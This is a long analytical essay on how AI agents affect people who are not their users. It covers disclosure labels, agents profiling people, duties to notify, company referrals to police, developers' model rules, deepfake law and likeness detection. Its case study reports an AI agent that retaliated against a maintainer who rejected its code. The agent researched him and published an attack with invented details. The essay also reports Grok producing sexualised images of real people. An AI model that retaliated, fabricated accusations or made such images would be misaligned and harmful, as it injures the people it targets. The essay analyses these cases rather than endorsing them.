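Requiring a label on every message that involves AI would go further than these cases justify, because the rule would also cover people who use AI as a writing aid. Someone with dyslexia may ask an AI to tidy up an email, and someone writing in a third language may need it to translate. They decided what to write and they stand behind it. Schilke and Reimann's results suggest that a label would make recipients trust them less, so a blanket rule would penalize the people who most need the help, and only those honest enough to comply.

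Many messages are also too trivial to matter. If an agent writes "running ten minutes late" to a friend, the friend cares whether it is true. A label on each such message would teach people to skip labels, as they already skip the confidentiality notices under office emails. Partial labelling has its own risk. Pennycook and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that warnings on some false headlines made people more inclined to believe the false headlines without one. If well-behaved agents all announce themselves, a scammer's agent that doesn't may look more human. (Labels on synthetic images face the same difficulty.)

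Labels also do not make AI-written arguments much less persuasive. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy that were labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled. The messages were about equally persuasive in each group. If the comments on r/changemyview had been honestly labelled, the moderators might have deleted them, but people who read them first might still have changed their minds.

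These objections apply more to labelling every message than to disclosure itself. A narrower rule would meet most of them. An agent should identify itself if no human has read the message before it is sent and the recipient may act on it by travelling, paying, handing over information or giving up time. The dyslexic writer would be exempt because she read her email before it was sent. The message to a friend about a ten-minute delay wouldn't need a label either, but the rule would cover Robb's buyer, Pell and Pike. It wouldn't cover the Zurich comments, because someone had read them, so it also needs to forbid using an AI to pose as a person who doesn't exist.

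The rule would also be easier to enforce if the software around the agent added the disclosure. Muse told a man on the doorstep that it was there, so its own account of what it is doing is a poor basis for a safeguard. The software can check whether the user opened a message before it went out and add a fixed line accordingly. That line has to be worded carefully. "Matt hasn't confirmed this time" gives the buyer only what he needs, while "Matt is out and hasn't seen this" would reveal to a stranger who has the address that the flat is empty.

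For Pell, the line might read: "I am an AI agent working for the recruiter named below, who has not read this message. Reply 'person' and he will answer you himself." Unlike most labels, this one gives her a way to reach the recruiter. A fraudster could copy it, so the message would still need some proof of who sent it.

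## Should an AI agent tell people that it is researching them?

When the recruiter's agent emailed Joan Pell, it could have added a line about itself. But telling her earlier that day, when it was reading her old forum posts, would have required a separate message about something she would never have noticed. People have always looked each other up without announcing it, and hardly anyone thinks a recruiter who types a name into a search engine has to notify that person. The first argument for treating agents differently is that they find much more than a person would.

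### What an agent can find in minutes

In 1989 the US Supreme Court decided a case about journalists who wanted the FBI's summary of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of the information in such a summary is already public, but scattered across courthouse files. The Court held that releasing the summary could still invade his privacy, because it would spare people the diligent search needed to collect those records. Lawyers call the protection people get from the difficulty of that search "practical obscurity".

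Agents remove much of the effort of researching someone. Pell's jobs, her forum posts and the other woman's bankruptcy had been online for years, but nobody had spent an afternoon putting them together. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) treats combining public traces as a privacy risk in itself, and its experiments used only public data. It also cites a 2024 press report about modified smart glasses that could reveal a stranger's personal details within seconds of the wearer looking at them.

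Staab and colleagues (2023) had language models guess facts about people, such as where they lived and what they earned, from their Reddit comments. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and the work cost about a hundredth of what it would with humans. Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could match accounts that belonged to the same person. At best, the models found 68% of the matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best older method found almost none. Pell's forum nickname may therefore protect her much less than she assumed when she chose it.

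Heiding and colleagues (2024) had an AI system research 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study of phishing. It produced accurate and useful information on 88% of them and inaccurate profiles of 4%. Newer models are much stronger, so the share of good profiles has probably risen. But even a low error rate matters when an agent can easily research many people. At a 4% error rate, 80 of the recruiter's 2,000 candidates would have a wrong profile, and people with common names would probably be over-represented among them.

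### The case for telling people

If Pell had heard about the search in time, she could have corrected the bankruptcy before the agent scored her. She could also have prepared to explain accurate findings, such as a forum argument from fifteen years ago.

Notice might deter private searchers as well as recruiters. A bored man may reconsider looking up a colleague's divorce if he knows she will be notified and fears that the notice will name him.

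Some laws already require this kind of notice. The GDPR requires most organisations to tell people about personal data collected from other sources, and American credit law requires notice of some investigative reports. But the GDPR exempts private individuals, and neither law covers the man who looks Pell up before dinner.

### LinkedIn's list of visitors

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, has for years shown members who has viewed their profiles. Consumer Reports explains that visitors are shown unless they change a setting. ContentIn's *What Is Private Mode on LinkedIn?* describes three options for visitors, who can appear with a name and headline, with only some general characteristics, or in private mode as "LinkedIn Member". No subscription lets a profile's owner identify a visitor in private mode.

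Members with a free account who switch on private mode can no longer see who has visited their profile. This is fair between equals, because anyone who wants to look unseen has to accept that others can do the same. But paying members keep their 90-day list of visitors even while they browse privately. People who look others up for a living have some of the best reasons to pay, so the exemption favors the searchers about whom a notice would be most useful.

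LinkedIn seems to have published nothing on how many visits the list prevents, and there is little independent evidence. The rush to Ratsit, the Swedish site that let people check each other's income anonymously, suggests that people look more when they can do it secretly. In 2018, Instagram tested a similar notice that told some users when a viewer had taken a screenshot of their temporary post, but it dropped the test within months without explaining what it had learned. We can be confident only that some LinkedIn visitors care about being seen, since LinkedIn built a way to view profiles without being identified.

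It would also be hard to make a similar list for searches by agents. LinkedIn can log visits because the visitor and the visited person both have accounts and the visit takes place on LinkedIn's own pages. The recruiter's agent put Pell's profile together from several sites, none of which had a record of the whole search. To give her a comparable list, AI developers would have to report searches about named people to some central service, which would work out which Joan Pell each one concerned. That service would hold a record of who had researched whom across an entire country, and a leak of that record would probably do more damage than most of the searches.

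### People who need to look without being seen

A woman who has left a violent man may want to know whether he is out of prison, whether he has moved to her town, and whether another woman has since taken him to court. If her agent notifies him that it is researching him, he learns that she is thinking about him and is probably afraid. He may also learn of an account she uses, which he can try to contact.

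British policy on a related problem puts the safety of the person asking first. Under a scheme known as Clare's Law, people in England and Wales can ask the police whether a partner has a history of abuse. Under official guidance, the police should consider whether informing the partner about a disclosure would put the applicant at greater risk, and should not inform the partner if it would.

Other people have similar reasons for not wanting the person they are researching to be told. A journalist investigating a company's accounts doesn't want its director to shred documents or pressure her sources. She will normally ask him to respond to her findings before publication, so he does get notice, but she chooses when. An office worker may suspect that his manager secretly owns the supplier that keeps winning contracts. EU law protects the identity of whistleblowers who make a report, but he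 has to do his research before he has anything to report. A notice could expose him even if it didn't name him, because only a few people could have known enough to ask. A prospective tenant who checks whether a landlord has a record of keeping deposits risks much less than the woman does, but if the landlord is told, the tenant may lose the flat to an applicant who didn't check.

Some questions about other people involve no investigation. Someone may ask an agent whether a colleague's messages amount to harassment, or what a brother's strange behaviour might mean, and the agent may look up the colleague's job or the brother's medication to give a better answer. Lawyers and doctors routinely hear about third parties and do not notify them. If an AI agent did, people would stop asking it such questions. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo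 and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that points this way. After Edward Snowden revealed how much the American government monitored the internet, people read fewer Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects and searched less for terms they thought might attract attention. This evidence concerns fear of the government, and fear that one's brother will soon get a message could well have a stronger effect.

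One compromise is to tell the subject that someone has researched him without saying who. This hides the searcher well only if other people are also likely to have looked him up. Suppose a violent man thinks there is a 20% chance that his former partner would look him up in a given week, and a 2% chance that anyone else would. The chance of at least one search that week is 1 − (0.8 × 0.98), or 21.6%, so if he gets a notice, he can be 0.2 / 0.216, or about 93%, sure that she searched for him. If he were a well-known politician whom other people look up in 90% of weeks, the same calculation would give about 22%.

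**Exempting people at risk.** Another compromise is to exempt anyone who has a good reason for secrecy, but an agent can't tell who has one. The woman and the man may type the same question about each other, and if claiming to be afraid is enough to switch off the notice, he can claim it too. If the exemption requires proof, she has to give an AI company a court order or a police report to ask a question that she could have asked a search engine anonymously.

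The best reply is that the woman would want to be told if he were searching for her, and it is true that such a warning could save her life. But he has strong reason to switch to a tool that sends no notices, such as a model he has downloaded or an ordinary search engine, while she may be using a popular assistant on its default settings, unaware that it would notify him. Notices would therefore tend to alert him to her searches without alerting her to his, which seems decisive against a general duty on agents to notify everyone they research.

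This argument is not enough to rule out a duty on organisations to tell people they are being researched. The recruiter has nothing to fear from Pell, and his company decides what happens to her. An employer that suspects an employee of theft has a better reason for secrecy, but only until the investigation ends.

### How the law handles secret inquiries

Legislators and courts have faced this conflict between secrecy and notice before, and they have mostly resolved it by limiting how long the secrecy can last.

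Anti-money-laundering law requires banks to report suspicious transactions to the authorities and forbids them from "tipping off" the customer by disclosing the report. The ban exists because a launderer who learned of the report could move the money. In the United States, a bank that has filed a report may not tell anyone involved in the transaction about it. In Britain, an employee who tips off a customer in a way likely to harm an investigation can go to prison for up to two years.

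The ban has no general end date, which can harm innocent customers. A British bank that asks the authorities for permission to make a suspicious payment may have to hold the money for weeks, or for months if a court extends the period, without giving the customer a proper explanation. American banks and other firms file millions of reports a year, most of which the people concerned will never hear about. Any rule requiring AI agents to tell people they are being researched would need an exception for these cases, because a bank's agent that told a customer why it was researching him could put the bank in breach of the law.

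Wiretap law takes a middle course. Under the American federal statute of 1968, investigators can listen in secret with a judge's order, but the judge must have a notice served on the people named in the order within 90 days after the interception ends. They learn about the order, the period it covered, and whether investigators intercepted their communications. The judge can postpone the notice for good cause. The judge also has discretion to notify other people whose conversations were overheard, such as a suspect's sister who phoned him, which makes this one of the few rules written with something like a non-user in mind.

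The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on when such notice is necessary. In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), five Germans, most of them lawyers, objected that the state could intercept their communications without ever telling them. The Court accepted that the state may have to keep surveillance secret even after it ends, since the danger that prompted it can continue for years. German law did require the state to notify people once this would no longer defeat the purpose of the surveillance. Bulgaria's law never required notice, and in 2007 the Court found that this violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

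A system can also be acceptable without notice. In *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010), the Court upheld a British system that had none, because anyone who suspected interception could complain to a special tribunal without first having to prove it. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the Court ruled against Russia, which offered neither notice nor a usable way to complain. So a person must either be told eventually or be able to have someone independent check based on a suspicion alone. Pell has a weak version of the second option, since she can complain to a data protection authority, but she would have to suspect something first.

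These cases concern states. The nearest case about a private searcher is *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). A supermarket manager had noticed large stock losses and filmed cashiers with hidden cameras for ten days. The Court accepted the secrecy because he reasonably suspected serious misconduct and had limited where and how long he filmed. It added that only an overriding need to protect significant public or private interests could justify the lack of prior notice. A company could hardly claim such a need for routine recruitment.

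### The duty to warn

In one line of cases, the law requires a confidant to speak up at once. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, even if that means breaking the patient's confidence.

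California has since limited the duty to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a victim the therapist can reasonably identify. Therapists can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

Even this narrow duty may do harm. Edwards (2014) compared American states before and after they adopted duty-to-warn laws and estimated that a mandatory duty increased homicides by about 5%. He attributed this to some patients avoiding therapy or concealing their violent thoughts, and to some therapists avoiding asking about them. A comparison of states can't rule out other causes, and 5% is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that touches so few patients. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that breaking confidentiality makes third parties safer.

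### When AI companies report a user

Like therapists, AI companies now have to decide when to report someone who may be dangerous, and they have hundreds of millions of users. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user who had conversations about gun violence, but it didn't inform the police. In February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 Anthropic detected messages in which a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. The company contacted the authorities, and police arrested her for making written threats, though she says she was using Claude as a diary.

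Cheon and colleagues studied what companies publish about such referrals, meaning reports to the authorities that no government requested. In October 2026 they collected 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Three of the researchers independently judged each company against criteria drawn largely from American rules on medical confidentiality, therapists and stored communications. The three agreed on 85% of the final judgments.

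OpenAI was the most specific of the six companies about referrals. On one reading of its documents, it was the only company to limit referrals to imminent risks to people, and it was the only one to state that trained staff make the decision. But its general privacy policy allowed broader sharing with governments, for example to protect property, and OpenAI did not state which document takes precedence. None of the six disclosed which facts would trigger a referral.

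None of the six companies stated that it tells users afterwards, either. This is odd, because five of the six promise in principle to notify users when a government requests their data, and Google and Meta add that if an emergency delays the notice, they will send it once the emergency has passed. A user is therefore more likely to hear about a search the police began than about one the company began. The study covers only published policies, so some companies may notify people without saying so publicly.

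Cheon and colleagues recommend telling the user once the risk has ended, with exceptions for investigations and continuing danger, and recording the reasons for any delay. They don't treat notice as a condition for a justified referral, partly because none of the rules they compared requires it. American wiretap law, which they didn't include, does require notice. It puts the duty on the court, which suggests that the authority that received the report should decide when to send the notice, since it knows when its investigation is over.

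The study covers the person the user threatens, who is the non-user in these cases, in much less detail. Some companies also alert parents or guardians, contacts the user has chosen, and crisis services, but not the potential victim. A therapist in California can meet the duty to protect by warning both the victim and the police, whereas a person threatened in a chatbot conversation depends on the police to pass the warning on, which they failed to do in the Tarasoff case.

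A company is less able than a therapist to warn the person at risk directly. It may have only a first name and part of a quarrel, it has never met the user, and the text could be fiction. The police can at least identify the person and check on the user before frightening anyone. But the company should ask the police to confirm that somebody has given the warning.

### What developers ask of their models

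The two leading American developers have published rules about notices that a model sends on its own, as distinct from reports by a company's staff.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* helps train Claude and is the company's final authority on how Claude should behave, though it does not cover some specialised models. It names the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to, which The Decoder lists as Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. Everyone else is a "non-principal". Claude should be honest and considerate towards non-principals, such as the other side in a negotiation, without representing their interests. It should not harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf, and it should give weight to privacy and freedom from undue surveillance.

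Pell would get little notice from this. The duty of honesty covers people Claude communicates with, and an agent that reads her posts without contacting her isn't deceiving her. The constitution also tells Claude to rule out, at least for now, reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. Messaging Pell without the recruiter's knowledge would be a similar but milder breach.

In the 27 October version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told models to prefer approaches that are minimally disruptive to users "as well as non-users". It also ruled out most unauthorised notices. A model may advise a user about a quarrel with a colleague, but it may never message the colleague on its own initiative, and it must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality.

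OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models which take more consequential actions need better judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", a phrase broad enough to include Pell.

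Other changes are mixed. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed comparison of the current version with the previous one, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI now gives more prominence to preventing the exposure of private information when it explains the purpose of its highest-level rules, which users cannot override. But it has moved the principle on controlling side effects, which contained the line about non-users in the October 2025 version, down to a level that users can override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although he mentions a view that it changes little in practice. He also reports that the "red line" principles are unchanged. These rule out mass surveillance, but their promise on privacy covers people "in their interactions with AI", and Pell has not interacted with the agent that is reading about her.

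Neither company appears to ask its model to notify people it is researching. This is probably right for a model acting alone, since it can't tell the woman from the man who is hunting her and can't take back a mistaken message. Not requiring notification also leaves the deployer free to choose. The logistics company, for example, could instruct its agent to write to every candidate it profiles.

### Other ways to protect the person

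OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* states that the company trains its models to decline certain requests for data about individuals, even when the data are public. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, for example, a model should supply the mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number, and it should help a user approach a firm about a partnership without compiling its employees' home addresses. OpenAI also counted some refusals as mistakes, such as declining to list local estate agents. Companies can also forbid uses in their terms. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, reports that Anthropic tightened its rules on surveillance from 12 November 2026.

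Refusal protects people even if they don't know that anyone is researching them, and it doesn't reveal who asked. But it works only for facts that are dangerous in themselves. A bankruptcy is a public record that employers may have good reason to check, so no sensible refusal rule would have stopped the recruiter's agent from reporting it.

The second option is to limit the detail to what the task needs, which for a payroll job means qualifications and experience, not forum posts. The agent could also show the source of each fact and warn the recruiter when two people may share a name. A warning such as "This bankruptcy may belong to a different Joan Pell" would have caught the error without notifying her. Limits are harder to apply to addresses, because several vague answers about where someone lives can together reveal a precise location.

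A third option is to keep a record of the search without telling anyone, so that a court or regulator can examine it if something goes wrong. OpenAI's 2025 rules called for a partial version of this, a structured record of what a user had authorised an agent to do, including the tools it could use, partly so that the platform could audit it.

The options work differently for different searchers:

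| Measure | A recruiter profiles Pell | A woman checks on a violent former partner | He tries to find her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that names the searcher | Pell can correct the bankruptcy | He learns that she is checking | She gets a warning, unless he uses another tool |
| Notice without a name | Pell doesn't know whom to write to | He can probably guess | She can probably guess, and take precautions |
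| Refusal to give home addresses | No effect on the bankruptcy | She can read court records but can't learn whether he has moved nearby | This agent doesn't lead him to her |
| Record for later inquiry | A regulator can reconstruct what the agent read | A leak could expose her | Police can trace him after a complaint |

For searches by private people, refusing to give out addresses does more good and much less harm than a notice, although it denies the woman one answer she really needs. When an organisation is deciding about someone, a notice naming the organisation is the only measure in the table that shows the profile to the person who can correct it.

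People who fear a search can also act in advance. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how to ask the company to remove personal data. Applicants must prove their identity and explain why removal is necessary. OpenAI weighs each request against freedom of expression and the public interest, including whether the person has a role in public life. A request might limit what ChatGPT tells people about Pell, but it would not remove the bankruptcy from the public page where the recruiter's agent found it.

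Keeping records is the measure most likely to harm the people it should protect. A log that lets the police trace a stalker also contains the woman's questions about him, and his lawyer may ask for it in a custody case. The safest approach would be to keep private users' searches for a short fixed period, release them only on a judge's order, and notify the user first unless the judge finds that notice would endanger someone. An employer's searches need less protection from Pell, so the company could keep those at least until her deadline to challenge her rejection has passed.

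## Should people be told when an AI writes about them or depicts them?

When an AI agent looks up a person, the search can stay private between the agent and its user. If the agent publishes what it found, or puts the person's face in a video, strangers learn about it, perhaps before the person does. A woman checking on a violent former partner has good reasons to keep her search secret, but someone who publicly accuses a private person has far fewer reasons to keep the accusation from them.

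### An attack with a link attached

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because it came from an AI agent and the project had set that task aside for people learning to contribute. The agent then reviewed his past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh reports that the agent's post presented invented details as fact in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the case.

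The agent notified him of the attack by tagging him in a comment on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code. The comment included a link and the words "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). The agent's own log, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), lists the comment under the heading "Counterattack".

The comment was rather good as a notice. It reached the right person within about two hours, linked to the full text, and came from an account that identified itself as an AI. But it was also part of the attack, because a hostile post puts no pressure on someone who hasn't seen it. A rule requiring agents to notify the people they write about would have changed nothing here.

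The notice didn't tell Shambaugh who was responsible. The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent reported the criticism it was getting, the operator had replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent had acted without instructions, 20% that the operator had directed the attack, and 5% that a human had pretended to be an AI.

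In March he still didn't know the operator's name. He told an interviewer that finding the operator would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address, then another to the email provider, and perhaps more after that (Weiss, in *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*). He didn't consider the post libellous, so he might not have sued even if he had known the name.

Shambaugh spent hours that same day writing a response, hoping to get the facts out before the agent's version spread. Because he already knew the author was an AI, he didn't fear that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. He also asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to preserve the account as evidence. He estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw still took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post (Shambaugh).

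He was lucky to have technical knowledge, a free day and readers, none of which Joan Pell has. If an agent wrote a similar post about her and didn't tag her, the next recruiter's agent might be the first to read it, and would add it to her profile beside the other woman's bankruptcy.

### A label for the viewer

European law now requires some AI-made content to carry a label, but the label is for the audience, not the person depicted. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required deployers who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) explains that people must be able to see or hear the label without special tools.

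The information is owed to people "exposed" to the deepfake, so the person it shows gets it only if she happens to watch. The European Commission counts realistic people who don't exist as "existing" for this purpose, so some deepfakes that need a label depict no real person who could be told. This approach makes sense for a rule meant to stop viewers from being fooled.

Suppose a software company makes an advertisement in which an AI-generated likeness of Joan Pell praises its payroll program. If the words "AI-generated" stay on the screen throughout, the company has met its duty under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, even if Pell never hears of the video. Under the guidelines, informing her is a matter for data protection law, protecting her image and voice is a matter for national rules, and a label doesn't legalise unlawful content. The company would probably have to notify her under Article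 14 of the GDPR, since it didn't get her image from her. If the label is missing, she can complain to the authority that supervises the AI Act, but she would first have to come across the advertisement.

Personal use is exempt, as it is from the Act's other duties on deployers. Under the Commission's May draft, this exemption is narrow, so someone who publicly posts a deepfake of a mayor can't call it a private activity. But a man who sends a fake video of Pell to three of her colleagues probably doesn't have to label it for them.

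Makers of generative systems must add machine-readable marks that help a platform recognise synthetic content. These marks record how a video was made but not whose face is in it, so a platform can't use them to find Pell.

Article 50(4) requires a label on AI-written text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. The operator said nobody had reviewed the attack on Shambaugh. But even if the rule had applied to a hobbyist in February, a label would have added little, because the agent's website already described it as an AI.

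The exception would have helped him more than the rule, because the guidelines expect whoever claims it to publish the name and contact details of the person, company or office responsible for the text. Someone who finds an error about herself in a reviewed article therefore knows whom to contact, while unreviewed text needs only a label.

An answer in a private chat falls outside the rule because nobody has published it. In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, learned from members of the public that ChatGPT had described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery case, when he had been the whistleblower. He received no automatic notice, and it is hard to see how he could have, since a chatbot may give a different answer each time and its maker can't tell which of millions of sentences about named people are false. A quick way to report such errors is more useful than a duty to announce them.

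### Should the subject hear before publication?

Shambaugh learned of the post only after it was public. Max Mosley, then president of the federation that governs Formula One racing, thought the law should have guaranteed him a warning beforehand.

In March 2008 the *News of the World*, a British Sunday newspaper, reported that Mosley had taken part in what it called a Nazi orgy. One of the women had secretly filmed it for the paper, which put extracts on its website. People watched them more than 1.4 million times in two days. Mosley asked for an injunction, but the judge refused because so many people had already seen the footage. He later won £60,000 for the invasion of his privacy, after the court found no Nazi theme and no public interest in the story.

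Mosley argued that money could not make the facts private again. He said that only a judge acting before publication could have protected him, so British law should have required the newspaper to warn him. In *Mosley v. the United Kingdom* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights severely criticised the newspaper's conduct but unanimously held that the right to private life does not require a legal duty to warn.

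The Court noted that European countries had no common practice on prior notice, and that a British parliamentary committee had recently considered a legal duty and rejected it. It reasoned that any duty would need an exception for stories in the public interest. The exception would have to cover editors who reasonably believed their story qualified, or they would be afraid to rely on it, and the *News of the World* could have claimed to believe that. The duty would also need a penalty. Some papers would pay a modest fine and publish anyway, while a punitive fine could deter serious reporting as well as gossip and might violate freedom of expression.

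Only some of this applies to an AI agent that publishes by itself. The concern about discouraging reporters matters much less when there is no reporter. Rathbun had no source to protect, and nobody was exercising the judgement that press freedom exists to defend. But penalties are a bigger problem, because a heavy fine won't deter an operator nobody can find. The public-interest exception would be just as easy to abuse, since an agent can add a paragraph about the public interest to anything. Rathbun's post already presented a dispute over a few lines of code as a struggle against discrimination.

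The exception in Article 50(4) draws a workable line. A journalist who drafts with AI, checks the result and takes responsibility for it should keep the freedom that the Court protected in *Mosley*, but an operator who lets an agent publish accusations that no human has read has a weaker claim to it. Countries may still legislate on this within the limits of free expression, because the judgment settled only what the European Convention on Human Rights requires.

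Earlier notice would have done less for Shambaugh than for Mosley, however. Mosley wanted to keep private facts secret, and a judge could have blocked their publication. Shambaugh was criticised for what he did in a public project. English courts rarely block a story that the publisher intends to defend as true, and American courts almost never block publication in advance. With earlier notice, Shambaugh could have corrected the invented details, but only if someone had been willing to listen.

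### Asking for comment

Journalists have a practice of asking their subjects for comment, which does much of what Mosley wanted without giving subjects a right to stop the story. In its code, the American Society of Professional Journalists tells reporters to seek out the people they criticise and let them respond. Britain's broadcasting code requires that people accused of wrongdoing normally get an "appropriate and timely opportunity to respond". English libel law also encourages the practice. Since a House of Lords decision in 1999, when a publisher claims to have acted responsibly on a matter of public interest, courts have considered whether it sought the subject's side.

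The journalist still decides when and how much to reveal, and the subject gets a chance to point out that it was another woman who went bankrupt.

Coverage of Shambaugh's own case shows what can happen without that call. Several reporters contacted him, but Ars Technica, a technology news site, did not. It published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. Ars Technica withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh thinks the system worked, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to repair.

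An agent could ask for comment with almost no effort by sending Pell the passages about her, waiting two days, and attaching her reply to the draft. But a person has to read that reply, because an agent that misread the evidence may also misread her correction.

Prior notice from an agent that wants something can also turn into blackmail. If Rathbun had sent Shambaugh the draft before publishing it, Shambaugh would have received a demand to accept its code, backed by a threat to publish. A newspaper's request for comment is different because the paper isn't offering to drop the story in return for a favour. An agent in a dispute with someone shouldn't be able to publish about that person without a human's approval, and whoever asks for comment should have no stake in the dispute.

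### Systems that look for a face

A written attack usually names its subject, who can search for that name. A video may show Pell without naming her, so somebody has to recognise her face. Facebook, YouTube and OpenAI have each built a system that could tell people about images of themselves.

Facebook came closest to doing this for ordinary people. From December 2017 it notified users when someone uploaded a photo in which its software recognised them, even if nobody had tagged them. The alert reached only people who had face recognition switched on and were allowed to see the photo, so a man who shared a picture with friends and excluded the woman in it triggered no alert. She would have needed one most. Facebook shut the system down in 2021 and said it would delete the face templates of more than a billion people. (A face template is a set of numbers that software calculates from a face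 so that it can compare it with others.)

YouTube's likeness detection looks for AI-made or altered videos. To enrol, a person gives YouTube a government ID and a short video of her face. The software compares her face with those in uploaded videos and lists possible matches in her account, which may include genuine clips of her. She can then ask for removal under YouTube's privacy rules, make a copyright claim if the video uses her own footage, or archive the match. YouTube may refuse a removal request, based on factors such as whether the video is realistic and whether it is parody.

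YouTube began opening the system in stages to creators in its partner programme in October 2025, and during 2026 extended it to politicians, officials, journalists and entertainers. One of its executives said enrolled creators have asked for few removals because most of what they found was harmless. If so, creators have benefited mainly from knowing how they are being depicted.

Sora, the video app OpenAI launched in September 2025, let users record their face and voice and decide who could put them in videos: nobody else, people they approved, mutual contacts, or everyone. Whoever made a video selected the person's stored likeness, so Sora could identify who was depicted without searching for faces. That person could see every such video, including other people's unpublished drafts, and could delete it or withdraw permission. But this covered only videos made through the feature, and a security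 company reported getting around Sora's identity checks within a day of the launch. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, and the app shut down the following month.

| System | How it identified the person | Who could use it | What she could do | Still running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook photo alerts | Compared new photos with her face template | Users who had face recognition on and could see the photo | Tag herself or contact the person who posted it | No, closed in 2021 |
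| YouTube likeness detection | Compares uploads with her enrolment video | Eligible people who enrol | Ask YouTube to remove the video | Yes, expanded in 2026 |
| Sora likeness controls | The maker selected her stored likeness | Users who had recorded themselves | Delete the video or withdraw permission | No, closed in 2026 |

All three depended on people handing over biometric data, which are measurements of the body that can identify them. If these data are stolen, people can't replace them as they could a password. In December 2025 critics pointed out that Google's privacy policy seemed to allow wider uses of the data people gave YouTube for enrolment. YouTube replied that it used the data only to verify identity and run the feature. Even if YouTube never uses the data for anything else, a woman hiding from a violent man has to decide whether to send a large company a clear video of her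 face and a copy of her ID to learn whether he is posting fakes of her.

People who don't enrol also lose some privacy. To find one enrolled person, the software has to examine the faces of everyone else in the videos it checks, including people who have never used the site.

Extending such a system to everyone would also produce false alerts. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, and people upload five million new faces a day. Each enrolled person would get about five false alerts a day. The company could require a closer match, but the software would miss more altered faces. YouTube can ask a professional creator to sort through a list of alerts like that, but Pell would probably stop opening it.

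### Intimate images

Labels do very little to help someone whose face has been put on a naked body. Even if viewers know the picture is fake, it can humiliate or frighten her, or cause her to lose a job.

Developers should begin by having their systems refuse requests for sexualised images of real people, because notifying those people is a poor substitute for not making the images. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, undress women in ordinary photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including some of children.

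The main American law on the subject, the Take It Down Act of May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal requirement.

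The only notice in this procedure goes from the victim to the platform. She must identify the image, help the platform find it, state that she didn't consent, and sign the request. Only she or someone acting for her can make the request, so a friend who discovers the image has to tell her before using the procedure. The Act doesn't require a platform to tell a woman that it has found or removed an intimate image of her. The platform may not know who she is, but it could easily find out when the uploader has added her name and employer, as people who want to humiliate someone often do.

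Victims can also use matching tools that don't need a template of their face. StopNCII, a free service for adults, turns an image into a digital fingerprint on the victim's own device, and participating platforms block files that match it. The image never leaves the device. But the victim must already have a copy of the image, and a newly generated fake will have a different fingerprint.

How people are told about an AI-generated image of them also matters. In 2023, Francesca Mani's New Jersey high school called her to the principal's office over the loudspeaker, so other pupils could hear who was being called in. Mani, then 14, learned there that somebody had used AI to turn a picture of her into a nude.

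### Victims who can choose not to hear

Survivors of child sexual abuse whose abusers recorded it may be told repeatedly about images of themselves. In the United States, crime victims have a right to notice of public court proceedings. When investigators find images of a known victim in a suspect's collection, the federal authorities can notify that victim about the case, and can notify them again if the images turn up in another case. Victims can decline these notices or have a lawyer receive them, and a parent or guardian decides for a child.

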